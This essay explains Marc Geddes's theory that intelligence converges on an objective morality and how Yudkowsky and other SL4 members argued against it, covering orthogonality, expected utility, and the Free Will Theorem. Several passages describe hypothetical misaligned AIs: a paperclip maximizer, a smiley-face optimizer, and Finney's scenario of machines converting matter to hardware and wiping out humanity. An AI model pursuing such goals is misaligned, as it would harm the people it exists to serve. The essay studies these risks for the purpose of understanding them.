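# Marc Geddes's "universal morality" and the SL4 mailing list's case against it

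## What was the SL4 list, and why did it argue about morality?

Marc Geddes's theory of "universal morality" comes from an early internet debate about whether a very intelligent machine would be good without anyone making it so. In 2004 and 2005 Geddes argued on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and the future, that one objective morality underlies all minds and that a mind gets closer to it as it becomes more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ran the list, and several other members disagreed. They thought an AI could be extremely intelligent and still pursue any goal, so its builders would have to give it good ones. Philosophers now mostly call that position the orthogonality thesis, a name Nick Bostrom gave it later.

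"SL4" is short for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky had drawn up a scale of imagined future technologies that places people by the level they can face with "calm acceptance", according to the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*. Level four was the most shocking. The list's first message was sent on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The list split off from Extropians, an older forum for transhumanists (people who want technology to carry humans past their biological limits). An earlier offshoot was the Singularitarian list of March 1999. Yudkowsky's announcement of it, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), reported complaints that Extropians had too little discussion of what to do now. In July 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, today the Machine Intelligence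 Research Institute, with the mission "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

SL4 members usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics", as Yudkowsky warned newcomers in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. According to *my recollection of how this all got started*, a participant's memoir on the site LessWrong, a central question at the time was whether artificial general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the memoirist came to agree, though some people never did. The memoir also names the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney, among others, but its writer is unsure which of them were on SL4 itself.

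### What a self-improving AI would want

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. People on SL4 expected one to arise when a program that was good at designing programs rewrote itself. Each new version would be better at rewriting, and the process might go far past the human level in a short time. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) concluded that no safety measure should depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such measures would fail in the long run. He therefore thought safety had to depend on the AI's goals. He called an AI "Friendly" if its goals were good for people and stayed that way as it improved itself.

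The list's members often discussed this in terms of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. For each possible action, an AI with such a function predicts the outcomes, multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. A more intelligent AI makes better predictions and finds more options, but no step in this procedure checks whether the numbers are good ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of an AI that humans had trained to make people smile. It might end up with a utility function that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

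Yudkowsky illustrates volition with Fred, who is choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, wrongly guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. His decision is for box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is for box B, so simply giving him box A would not help him much.

### Moral truth and moral motivation

When people on the list asked whether a superintelligence would be moral, they often failed to distinguish two claims. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. For example, cruelty would be wrong even if every mind approved of it. The motivation claim is that any sufficiently intelligent mind that knew the moral truth would act on it. Someone can accept moral realism and reject the motivation claim. On that view, a superintelligence might know that killing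 people is wrong, much as it knows the boiling point of water, and kill them anyway because none of its goals refer to wrongness.

Geddes's argument depends on two claims. The universal morality he described has to exist, or an AI could not get closer to it as it became more intelligent. Knowing that morality also has to motivate the AI to act morally, or its understanding of ethics would protect nobody. Even if both claims are true, humans might not be safe, because the moral truth might not favour them. A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had been ready to accept that possibility.

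### Yudkowsky's earlier hope

In the late 1990s, on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky defended a position he called "Externalism". One of its premises was that nobody yet knows what the objective morality is. He didn't claim to know that there was one, but he thought he should act as if there were and leave a superintelligence to find it.

He later reconstructed the reasoning behind this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several autobiographical essays from 2008. It was an expected-utility argument. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of any action is then p times its value if life has meaning, plus (1 − p) times zero. The second term is always zero, so one may plan as though life has meaning. Humans have failed to work out what the meaning is, and a superintelligence could, so one should build a superintelligence.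 By this reasoning, anyone who objected that it might wipe out humanity was saying either that wiping out humanity is right, or that nothing is right, in which case the objection had no force.

The arithmetic is sound, because a case in which all actions are equally good can't help anyone choose between them. But the reply to the objector leaves out the possibility that there is a right thing to do and the superintelligence knows what it is, but does something else. The older Yudkowsky found the same gap in his earlier thinking. He had assumed the motivation claim without noticing, picturing "should" as a force that would bind any mind that derived it.

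Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, made two objections to the argument in December 1998. In *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?* (Bostrom 1998), he denied that humans are morally ignorant, since probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He also argued that if people already know some moral truths, these bear on how and when to build a superintelligence. If waiting one year would dramatically raise everyone's chance of surviving its arrival, he thought, the right thing would be to wait.

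Three days later Bostrom (1998) wrote to the list again, this time about motivation. He granted that a superintelligence could work out what any human moral system requires, including how its authors meant it to apply to particular cases. But he said its builders would still have to choose a system that places great value on human survival and give the machine "a strong desire to live by this moral system". Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong. He imagined a machine with too rigid a definition of "human" keeping people alive for billions of years and forbidding them even to relieve their own boredom. He also said that making sure superintelligences would be kind to humans "would be immoral". Bostrom replied that safeguards, such as a clause letting democratic decisions overrule other rules, could reduce the risk of a bad definition, and that people were entitled to want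 to survive.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on one point. Writing down human values without a disastrous mistake is hard, and he spent the following years on that problem. But the difficulty of building in good goals is not evidence that a machine without them would find them by itself.

In January 1999 he went further. Asked what "objective morality" could mean, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Subjective Morality*, suggested "the set of choices made by an SI" (a superintelligence). He hoped that all superintelligences would choose alike, or at least that there would be some choices none of them made. The AI would begin with "all goals at zero value", since any goal its programmers put in would be an unjustified assumption. This definition makes the motivation claim true by fiat, because whatever a superintelligence does counts as moral, but it gives humans no reason to expect to like the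 result.

That November, a message from Hal Finney's address, signed only "Hal", gave a concrete example of the danger. Finney (1999), in *Re: SOC: Tractatus Theopoliticus*, supposed that Yudkowsky's machines had a single goal, to find the absolute morality, and that no such thing exists. When the machines find nothing, they conclude that they need to be smarter, so they turn all available matter into computing hardware, which means wiping out the human race. After consuming half the galaxy, they decide that there was never anything to find and kill themselves. This objection does not quite apply to Geddes's theory, because he says the morality is already in every mind. But if he is wrong about that, an AI whose builders had trusted him would have nothing else to restrain it.

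### How he gave it up

Yudkowsky traced his old confidence to an argument with his parents' generation. Adults kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was obviously false, because he had used his own intelligence to build his code of ethics, and he reasoned that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality" (*My Childhood Death Spiral*). He told SL4 much the same on 29 December 2004 in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, where he admitted that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (Yudkowsky, 2004). He still thought the adults were wrong about humans, in whom intelligence and morality are related, but defending that point had set him up for the mistake about AIs.

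The change took years. In 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life is meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. So Yudkowsky began working out a fallback morality in case superintelligences do not get their motives from pure logic. He published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, but according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he still thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan that year, and even in 2002 he wasn't sure the original plan would have failed.

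He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he finally changed his mind because of the general idea of an optimization process, anything that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Human intelligence and natural selection both do this, as did a mindless device in a science fiction story he was writing. Once he saw intelligence as one such process, he could see that it would steer toward whatever its utility function ranked highest, with no further step for recognizing that the goal was bad. He also saw that his old blank-slate design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including "computers without programs to run", an outcome close to Finney's scenario.

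The date of this change is less clear than the reason for it, because Yudkowsky wrote these essays years afterwards, said he could not stand to reread his old writing, and was unsure of the order of events. Timelines puts the whole change between 2000 and 2003. By his account, the decisive moment came after he had put online a draft paper that he announced on SL4 in April 2002. By May 2004 he was calling a Friendly AI an "Optimization Process" in print, so the break came between those dates. So when Geddes argued on SL4 that intelligence leads to goodness, he was arguing with a man who had recently hoped for something similar.

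### Opinion on the list in February 2004

Other SL4 members did not all agree with Yudkowsky. Two posts from a long discussion of ethics in early February 2004 show how widely members could disagree, though neither post relied on a morality that would enforce itself.

Goertzel (2004), in *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, distinguished specific rules ("don't kill people"), ethical systems that generate new rules for new situations, and abstract principles about what is desirable in the universe. He modeled this on science, where researchers with rival theories can still agree on a general aim, such as making conjectures with more empirical support than the old ones. For ethics he proposed the Principle of Joyous Growth, which is to bring about more positive experience for sentient minds and more growth in the world at large. He thought an AI should have a firm grounding in this principle, know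 how to judge ethical systems by it, and start with one particular system. He thought Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would do reasonably well as that starting system.

Goertzel hoped that the broad principle would keep the AI's ethics stable as it rewrote itself, which sounds a little like Geddes. But he also named a rival, the Principle of Human Stability, which would preserve the present human way of life as closely as possible, and he acknowledged that some people might prefer it. He did not say that the universe imposes Joyous Growth on anyone, so somebody has to choose between the two principles and build that choice into the AI.

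Rafal Smigrodzki answered the next day that this was still ethics by preference. He wanted a way to evaluate ethical systems without first consulting one's own desires. In *RE: Ethical theories*, Smigrodzki (2004) again drew an analogy with science. A good research programme produces conjectures that come true, and a good ethical programme produces rules that people will come to accept, widely and stably. He called this "predictive ethics". Which rules survive depends on what happens in the world, and sometimes the people who follow the losing rules are eliminated. He therefore rejected "objective ethics" and favoured "volitionism", the idea that the best rules come from careful study of what sentient beings want and how those wants interact with the physical world.

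Which rules survive is an observer-independent fact, but that does not make the idea moral realism in any useful sense. A rule that spread because its followers exterminated everyone else would score well, and predicting that people will accept a rule gives nobody a reason to accept it now. Smigrodzki anticipated part of this complaint, conceding that the idea might sound like fatalism or "a strange tautology". He said he was offering a test for ethical systems, not another system.

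Yudkowsky's own proposal, also based on volition, followed in May. A Friendly AI should begin by working out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. This extends the example of Fred and the boxes to the whole species, and adds moral growth to the missing facts. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The proposal requires no moral truth outside human minds, and under it the AI would care about human wishes only if its builders made it care. Geddes's 2005 post objected to this choice of foundation.

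## What did Geddes claim, and do his arguments work?

Geddes described his theory on SL4 on 20 May 2004, crediting Yudkowsky's recent posts with prompting the last pieces of it. Geddes (2004), in *More musings*, expressed it as a formula:

Universal Morality x Personal Morality = Mind

Geddes defined Universal Morality as the complete concept of "Goodness". He held that there is only one, and that every sentient mind already contains all of it. Personal Morality is the set of arbitrary goals a mind has because of its physical make-up. In humans, these goals come from biology and evolution. Personal Morality can vary in many ways, and Geddes thought it accounted for all the differences between minds. He called the result "Mind", or a being's goal system.

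Geddes used the "x" to mean an interaction between two images, one laid over the other, rather than arithmetic. In his account, Personal Morality interferes with Universal Morality and produces a blurred picture of Goodness mixed with arbitrary elements. Neither term has a numerical value, so nobody can calculate anything with the formula.

### The hologram

Geddes compared concepts to holograms. If a hologram is cut in half, each half still shows the whole picture, only less sharply. He thought that even a being of very low intelligence has some grasp of the most abstract idea, because it sees the whole idea at low resolution, and more intelligence sharpens the image. Humans are unsure what good and evil are but can more or less recognize them, so on this view they have a poor image of the right thing. A self-improving AI would see the same thing more and more clearly. Geddes concluded that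 humans can therefore say something about a superintelligence's morality, even though it would understand far more than they do.

In the post's hologram passage, Geddes says that intelligence sharpens the image. In the passage on the formula, he says that a change to Personal Morality does, which humans would make through self-discipline and by altering their own biology. If intelligence is enough, the builders of an AI can leave its morals alone. If Personal Morality also has to change, a very intelligent AI with the wrong arbitrary goals might still see Goodness dimly. Geddes described the problem of Friendly AI as finding out how to optimize Personal Morality so that Universal Morality can "shine through", so in 2004 he was not claiming that any AI would become good by itself. His designers have an easier job than Yudkowsky's, since they only need to remove interference and don't have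 to supply the good goals. But they still have to know which goals interfere, and their only guide is the low-resolution image they already have.

The analogy explains what the theory would mean but gives no reason to believe it. People may recognize much the same things as good because they have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history. If so, a mind with a different design might contain no such image. The formula also assumes the motivation claim. A sharper image of something is a better understanding of it, but a mind can understand something without wanting it. Geddes closes this gap by treating "mind" and "goal system" as the same thing, which makes everything a mind contains one of its goals.

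### The laws of cognition

Geddes returned to the subject on 5 August 2005 in *Geddes's final hurrah* (Geddes, 2005), a message he presented as his exit from the list. He left out the formula and offered four arguments, each of which he said proved objective morality.

Geddes aimed his opening argument at volition, which Yudkowsky had made the basis of Friendly AI. Smigrodzki had asked on the list how value could form without desire. Geddes argued that nobody can think about what people want, or act on it, without a process of thinking, and that this process obeys laws that determine how thoughts correspond to physical states of the brain. He argued that these laws must be the same for all sentient beings and are therefore objective. He also thought that cognition must be more important than volition, because volition depends on it. In his view, someone who helps another person values that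 person's desires, but also values the thinking that makes it possible to help. Geddes concluded that the real foundation of value is "self actualization", the ability to understand our true nature (the laws of cognition themselves) and act on it.

If such laws exist and are universal, they apply to every decision anyone makes. When a nurse decides to give a patient painkillers and a thief decides to steal them, the same laws connect each decision to a state of the brain. Following the laws of cognition can't make the nurse a better person than the thief, because he follows them too, and nobody can break them the way people can break a moral rule.

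In *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, Felis describes a widespread presumption that a scientific theory of human nature supports only factual claims, from which no conclusions about value follow. Geddes could reject that presumption, but he then needed a premise connecting how minds work to what they should want. The closest premise in his post is that whatever volition depends on must matter more than volition. That is not true in general. Parents can't love their children without oxygen, but they value oxygen as a means and don't conclude that it matters more than their children. A mind that wanted only paperclips would likewise value its own thinking as a means to making more paperclips.

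### Joining predictions to values

The next argument starts from a sound observation about AI design. An intelligence that only predicts will never act. To act, it must predict the consequences of its options and evaluate them, so it must connect its predictions to its values. Geddes said the process connecting them is not itself a desire and must follow ordered rules, since random ones would produce random behavior. He then said these rules, being objective, would be an objective morality.

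Decision theorists have a standard rule of just this kind, the expected-utility procedure that SL4 members had in mind when they discussed utility functions. For an action a with possible outcomes o, it is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ means the sum over all outcomes.

Suppose two AIs each control a shipment of steel, which they can send either to a hospital that needs surgical instruments or to a paperclip factory. The AIs agree about every fact, including the chance that the shipment gets lost on the way, and differ only in their utility functions. One cares mostly about patients and the other mostly about making paperclips, a goal Yudkowsky mentioned on the list in February 2004.

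| Outcome | Probability if sent to the hospital | Probability if sent to the factory | Utility for the patient AI | Utility for the paperclip AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient is saved | 0.8 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| The factory makes paperclips | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 100 |
| The shipment is lost | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For the patient AI, the hospital is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and the factory 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it sends the steel to the hospital. For the paperclip AI, the hospital is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the factory 0.9 × 100 = 90, so it sends the steel to the factory. Both apply the same objective rule correctly but make opposite choices. By that rule, the paperclip AI would be mistaken to help the patient.

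More intelligence doesn't make the two AIs agree. Suppose both find a safer route to either destination, so that a shipment now arrives 99 times in 100. The paperclip AI's total rises from 90 to 99 for the factory, but only from 0.8 to 0.99 for the hospital. It has become better at getting paperclips, but its goal hasn't changed.

Geddes was right that the connecting rule is not a desire and that many different minds might share it, but he was wrong to call it a morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* gives two senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that some group or person actually accepts. In the normative sense, it is the code that all rational persons would put forward under specified conditions. Perhaps all rational agents would accept the expected-utility rule, but it isn't a code of conduct in either sense,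 because whether it ranks the hospital or the factory higher depends on which numbers someone puts in.

### Heuristics as value judgments

Geddes took his third starting point from another list member, Wei Dai, who had defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems with limited computational resources. An AI with limited time and memory can't try every line of argument, so it needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding which to pursue. Geddes said these heuristics are value judgments. Even mathematicians talk about an elegant proof or a beautiful argument. He concluded that a mind needs some values as well as raw intelligence to solve anything difficult.

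He then asked his readers to imagine a knob that turns up IQ. A more intelligent mind takes on more complex problems, which have far more possible lines of argument, so it relies more on heuristics. Past some threshold, Geddes argued, value judgments dominate problem-solving, and intelligence becomes increasingly hard to tell apart from morality.

The first half of this is correct, and chess shows why. If each position allows about thirty moves, looking six moves ahead (three for each side) means considering 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million. Looking ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion. A traditional chess program therefore stops at a certain depth and scores each position it has reached. A crude scoring rule counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then subtracts the opponent's total from the program's own. Better rules also include factors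 such as the king's safety. Programmers call such a rule an evaluation function, and it is a value judgment in Geddes's sense, since the program uses it to judge which lines are worth pursuing.

A chess program's score for a position has no moral content. A program that scores positions better wins more games, but it doesn't become kinder to its opponents. Reading more into such scores has awkward consequences. *In the infinite game there is no win condition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a chess AI has to represent losing a piece as something negative, and that one could then ask whether repeatedly beating it amounts to torture. The same question would arise for a great many programs, because all kinds of software represent value somehow.

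The heuristics also depend on the goal. In one variant of chess, players try to lose all their pieces. A program for that game needs heuristics as much as an ordinary chess program does, but it has to treat a queen it can't get rid of as a burden. Improving either program makes its heuristics better suited to its own goal and doesn't move it toward the other's. Geddes's argument requires the growing number of value judgments to include moral ones, but he gives no reason why it should. Planning to rob a bank requires more judgments than planning to rob a garden shed, but the additional judgments need not be moral ones.

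### The Free Will Theorem

The remaining argument uses a then-new result in mathematical physics. In 2004, the Princeton mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen had proved that if experimenters have some free will, so do elementary particles. Geddes reasoned that volition must therefore be a fundamental property of reality, which even inanimate objects possess. Because he considered morality a corollary of volition, he concluded that particles are moral agents and that morality is objective.

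Conway and Kochen's own paper came out the following year. Conway and Kochen (2006), in *The Free Will Theorem*, considered a type of particle for which physicists can measure the square of the spin in any chosen direction and always get 0 or 1. They made three assumptions about physics:

- SPIN: measurements in three perpendicular directions give two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- TWIN: experimenters can prepare two distant particles that give the same answer when measured in the same direction.
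- FIN: there is a finite limit to how fast information can travel.

They then proved that if no information that could have reached the experimenters fixes which directions they choose, then no information that could have reached the particles fixes how the particles respond.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one experimenter is on Earth and the other on Mars, and that past information determines how each particle will respond to any measurement. No signal from Earth reaches Mars in time, so the Mars particle's result for a given direction can't depend on what the Earth experimenter measures. By TWIN, the particle on Earth must give the same result for that direction, whichever two others the experimenter measures with it. A single list must therefore assign a 0 or a 1 to every direction, and by SPIN every perpendicular triple on it must contain exactly one 0. Conway and Kochen give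 a set of 33 directions for which no such list can exist. The proof relies on the experimenters' freedom because the list needs an entry for every direction they could have chosen, including those they did not choose.

"Free" here means only that the past does not determine what happens. Geddes might have noticed this at the time. He had quoted a sentence from a web page which, according to a blog at Microsoft, summarized a public lecture by Conway. In April 2005 brainwagon's *Big Thoughts for a Friday* had quoted the same passage along with the next sentence, which explains free will as behavior that is "not completely predetermined". That is much less than volition, because a particle, unlike Fred, who wanted the diamond in Yudkowsky's example, has no wants and no false beliefs to correct. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) makes a similar point about ordinary free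 will, which it describes as a rational agent's power to choose among alternatives. It says that adding indeterminism alone leaves out the sense of control and of making a deliberate choice.

Geddes also dropped the theorem's condition. He first stated the theorem correctly, as a claim about what follows if humans have volition, but a paragraph later he wrote that particles had been mathematically proven to have free will. Conway and Kochen acknowledge that they can't prove that experimenters are free, since everything in the universe might already be settled, as in a film on its second showing. The mistake matters less now, because Kochen's *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) derives the particle's freedom from the physical axioms alone. But the particle is still free only "in the sense that it is not determined by" earlier events, so the stronger theorem supports Geddes's claims about morality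 no better than the original did.

Conway and Kochen did have some sympathy for the idea that human freedom starts with particles. In *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008), they called their use of "free will" deliberately provocative and said it was natural to suppose that the freedom of particles ultimately explains our own. They added that nobody yet understands the connection. In the 2006 paper, they described most of the particles' decisions as "mere ineffectual flutterings" that nearly cancel out on a large scale, though they believed that brains somehow prevent some of the cancellation.

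Even if they are right about brains, the argument fails at its last step. A cat has wants and acts on them, but few people think it does wrong when it kills a bird. So volition is not enough to make something a moral agent. Moral agents can also act badly, since the term covers anyone who can be blamed. A superintelligence that inherited real freedom from its particles could still behave badly.

### Putting the four together

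Geddes finished by combining the arguments (he swaps the numbers of the first two in that part of the post). He argued that the process joining predictions to values is not part of volition, so it must depend on the objective laws of cognition. From this he inferred that the ability to make correct value judgments goes with the ability to predict. He also claimed that moral laws are built into every sentient brain, because brains consist of particles and particles are moral agents. Intelligence needs heuristics, which he counted as value judgments, and by the previous steps those judgments must be objective. Since more intelligence requires better value judgments, he concluded that intelligence and morality become almost the same thing at a high enough IQ.

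Alone, the argument from heuristics shows at most that intelligent minds make many value judgments, which might all be subjective. Geddes wanted the other three arguments to supply the objectivity, but "objective" means something different in each. The laws of cognition are objective in the way physical laws are, and the expected-utility rule, which joins predictions to values, is objective in the way a rule of calculation is. The theorem about particles concerns behavior that the past does not determine. None of these makes a value judgment correct. A paperclip maker's judgment that steel should go to the factory obeys the laws of cognition, follows from the expected-utility rule and takes place in a machine made of the same particles as everything else.

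The combined argument also proves too much. If thinking itself requires moral laws, every thinker already follows them, including cruel ones. The 2004 theory could explain cruelty, because Personal Morality blurred the image of Goodness. Geddes left out Personal Morality in 2005, and with it the design problem. He now held that a sufficiently intelligent mind would be moral whatever its other goals, a much bolder claim that his earlier theory gave him some reason to doubt.

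The argument from heuristics is still the best of the four. Its premise is true and not trivial, since no mind with limited resources can solve hard problems without some sense of what is worth pursuing. It is also the only one that gives a reason for values to matter more as intelligence increases, which is what Geddes needed to show about a superintelligence. The others, if they worked, would apply equally to minds of any intelligence. To complete the argument, he needed a kind of problem that no mind could solve without caring about someone else's interests. Problems that involve people seem most promising, because an AI that negotiates with humans has to judge accurately what they want, but a con artist can do that without caring about their interests.

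## How did Yudkowsky and other list members answer him?

There is no known reply on SL4 to Geddes's posts of May 2004 and August 2005, although someone may well have written one. List members discussed the same issue in other threads, and Yudkowsky criticized Geddes by name in a 2008 essay. Geddes answered Yudkowsky's essays of that year with an imaginary dialogue.

### What paperclips are for

In February 2004, three months before Geddes described his formula, Keith Henson and Yudkowsky were discussing an AI that turns everything in sight into paperclips. Henson was answering the argument that such an AI could learn everything its task requires without inner conflict, because "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". He doubted the target would stay constant. If the AI thought about what paperclips are used for, it might switch from metal to plastic, or to report covers, which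 do the job better. It might then reconsider sticking papers together at all and start making magnetic media.

An office manager would reason like this because she wants her papers kept together, and paperclips are only a means to that. But Henson's AI starts by wanting paperclips and somehow ends up wanting what the people who use them want. Geddes's theory needs a similar step, from understanding what is good to wanting it.

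Another member took an approach closer to Geddes's. *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, posted in August 2005, the month of Geddes's farewell post, argued that at a crucial moment in its thinking, the first AI would realize that possible motivations divide into two classes, much as infinite series either converge or diverge. The division has to do with sentient beings, which are fragile, orderly and extremely rare in a universe full of disordered junk.

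An AI could agree with all of this and still not care about sentient beings. A mathematician can sort series into convergent and divergent without preferring either kind. Rarity also doesn't make something worth protecting. For example, few people want more smallpox virus, even though it is now extremely rare.

### Counting possible minds

In his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky criticized people who think a Friendly AI needs only one great moral principle. He thought it was an even worse mistake to believe that nobody has to program the principle in because any AI must reach it unaided. He named Geddes and the novelist John C. Wright as examples of people who believed this. He was gentler about the hope that an AI free of human constraints would find its own way to virtue, which he said he had held himself in 1996.

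Yudkowsky first asked his readers to consider only minds whose specification fits in a trillion bits (0s or 1s). That allows about 2 to the trillionth power possibilities, a number with some 300 billion digits. A claim about all these minds has that many chances to be false, since a single exception refutes it, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has just as many chances to be true. This suggests that for any argument, however convincing to humans, some possible mind doesn't accept it.

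The size of the number matters only if exceptions are possible at all. Suppose there are ten million minds, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being an exception. The probability of finding no exceptions is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. With 2 to the trillionth minds, it is zero for all practical purposes. But if each mind's chance of being an exception is exactly zero, there will be none, however many minds there are. The claim that every even number is divisible by two has infinitely many chances to be false and is still true. Geddes thought that containing Universal Morality was part of being a mind, much as being divisible by two is part of being an even number. The count alone can't show that he was wrong.

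Yudkowsky's other argument is more of a problem for Geddes. He imagined a mind in which a certain transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. He then imagined a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under a trapdoor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The second mind rejects the argument without breaking any law of physics. For the argument to convince this mind too, something that nobody built into it would have to appear and stop the grey man. Yudkowsky concluded that compulsion is "a property of minds that process arguments", not of the arguments.

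### Why an argument needs the right kind of mind

Yudkowsky replied that the code is the AI, and that no separate reader exists to judge it. People tend to imagine a computer reading its program like a servant who can refuse an unreasonable order. But a program that stores the sentences "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" will conclude that Socrates is mortal only if it has a procedure for drawing conclusions. Adding a sentence that says the conclusion follows doesn't help, because the program just stores that sentence too. A moral argument requires even more, because the mind must also have something that turns "I ought to do this" into action.

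Two minds that reason correctly can still disagree. In Yudkowsky's example, someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, and two reasoners estimate the chance that the next ball is red. Both use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence. One starts by treating every proportion of red balls as equally likely, which leads to Laplace's Rule of Succession. The rule adds one to the number of red balls drawn and two to the number of draws, giving (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. The other reasoner arrives at 2/7 because it started with a different belief about the barrel. For example, it might have been certain that the barrel originally held six red balls and six white ones. After the five draws, two of the seven remaining balls would be red.

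Yudkowsky said that removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock, not a perfectly neutral judge that could settle such disagreements. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, from July 2008, he recalled having thought that even a "ghost of perfect emptiness" would see that it ought to think about morality. But thinking means running some particular computation, and the ghost would need a reason to expect better answers from that computation than from a Ouija board. The AI he had proposed in 1999, with "all goals at zero value", would have had the same problem.

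A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* suggested giving an AI a lot of knowledge about what humans think is right and wrong, then letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would run while the AI made that judgment, and where it would come from. The commenter answered that if people already knew this, the AI wouldn't be smarter than they are, and that other code, influenced by real-world data, might have written the code that makes the judgment.

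This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A chess program can work out its own evaluation function by playing against itself, and its programmers may not foresee what it learns, but they still have to tell it what counts as winning. An AI that revises its moral judgments likewise needs some way to tell an improvement from a mistake, and the reader didn't say where the AI would get one.

### Possible minds and likely ones

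The grey man proves that exceptions are possible, which is enough to refute the claim that some argument would convince every mind. It doesn't show that exceptions are likely among the minds people would build. The count of trillion-bit minds doesn't show this either, because engineers don't choose at random from all possible designs.

Someone defending Geddes could therefore retreat to a more modest claim. People want AIs that accept sound arguments, since an AI that rejected them would be a poor engineer or doctor. So perhaps any AI worth building would also accept a sound argument for being moral. That might be true, but the defender still has to produce the argument. It would have to start from premises that a paperclip maker accepts and lead it to give up paperclips for something else.

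The two AIs with the shipments of steel followed the same decision procedure and differed only in their utilities, so a builder could produce an AI that is indifferent to morality without installing a grey man. This makes Yudkowsky's worry more realistic than his example suggests, although it doesn't show how often builders would make the mistake.

### The comparison with mathematics

A good objection to all this is that the grey man could just as well sit under the transistor that registers a proof that there are infinitely many primes. For any mathematical proof, some possible mind rejects it. That doesn't make mathematics arbitrary, so the existence of minds that reject a moral argument shouldn't count against morality either.

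Yudkowsky would accept much of this. He began the essay with people who worry that if some mind could never be persuaded that the sky is blue, then "the sky is blue" is only an arbitrary opinion. He thought this conclusion was wrong, and that whatever makes something valid or objective can't be an argument that convinces every physically possible mind. So the essay counts against the motivation claim but doesn't refute moral realism.

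A version of the objection that helps Geddes more is that superintelligences would presumably agree about most of mathematics even though minds that reject it are possible, so perhaps they would agree about morality as well. But a mind has a reason to get mathematics right whatever its goals are, because bad reasoning makes it fail at them. If a paperclip maker thinks that 7 + 5 = 11, it will order eleven parts for a machine that needs twelve, and the machine won't run. Indifference to cruelty doesn't lose it any paperclips, so it has no similar reason to start caring when it improves itself.

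Almost every goal gives a mind some reason to think well, but only some goals and circumstances give it a reason to behave well. A mind can still reject a theorem it never uses and lose nothing, and it may even gain if somebody rewards it for doing so. Cruelty can also work against a mind that needs others to cooperate with it. But that gives it a reason to treat well only those who can help or harm it, and a superintelligence might not need anyone.

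### The imaginary superintelligence

Geddes (2008) gave his side of the argument in *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, which he posted on 1 September to a different mailing list, the Everything List. The dialogue is set in 2100. Yudkowsky has just been revived from cryonic suspension, and a superintelligence corrects him on one subject after another.

Geddes has the fictional Yudkowsky ask a good question. Even if a stone tablet in the sky says "create beauty", why should he obey it, and why would it match what humans value? The superintelligence answers that universal values are "implicit in successful cognition". It argues that a mind couldn't reason at all without some built-in sense of beauty, because it needs one to apply Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Occam's razor in turn gives the mind sensible priors, the beliefs it starts from before seeing any evidence.

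This addresses the objection, because if every mind that can reason already has the right values, Geddes doesn't need an argument that would convert a mind without them. The fictional Yudkowsky protests that nobody can convince a perfectly empty mind or teach morality to a rock. The superintelligence agrees, but says that this misses the point because a general intelligence needs the right values to work at all. Geddes thus accepts that an AI's values have to be part of its design, but denies that anyone could leave them out and still have an intelligent machine.

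The dialogue also improves on his 2005 argument about heuristics by naming a particular preference that reasoning requires. He was right that a mind needs some such preference. The five balls from the barrel aren't enough to choose between 5/7 and 2/7, so a reasoner has to find some possibilities more plausible than others from the start. One way to make Occam's razor precise is to give each hypothesis a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits needed to describe it. A 10-bit hypothesis then gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about 1/1,000,000, so the simpler one is roughly a thousand times more plausible before any evidence.

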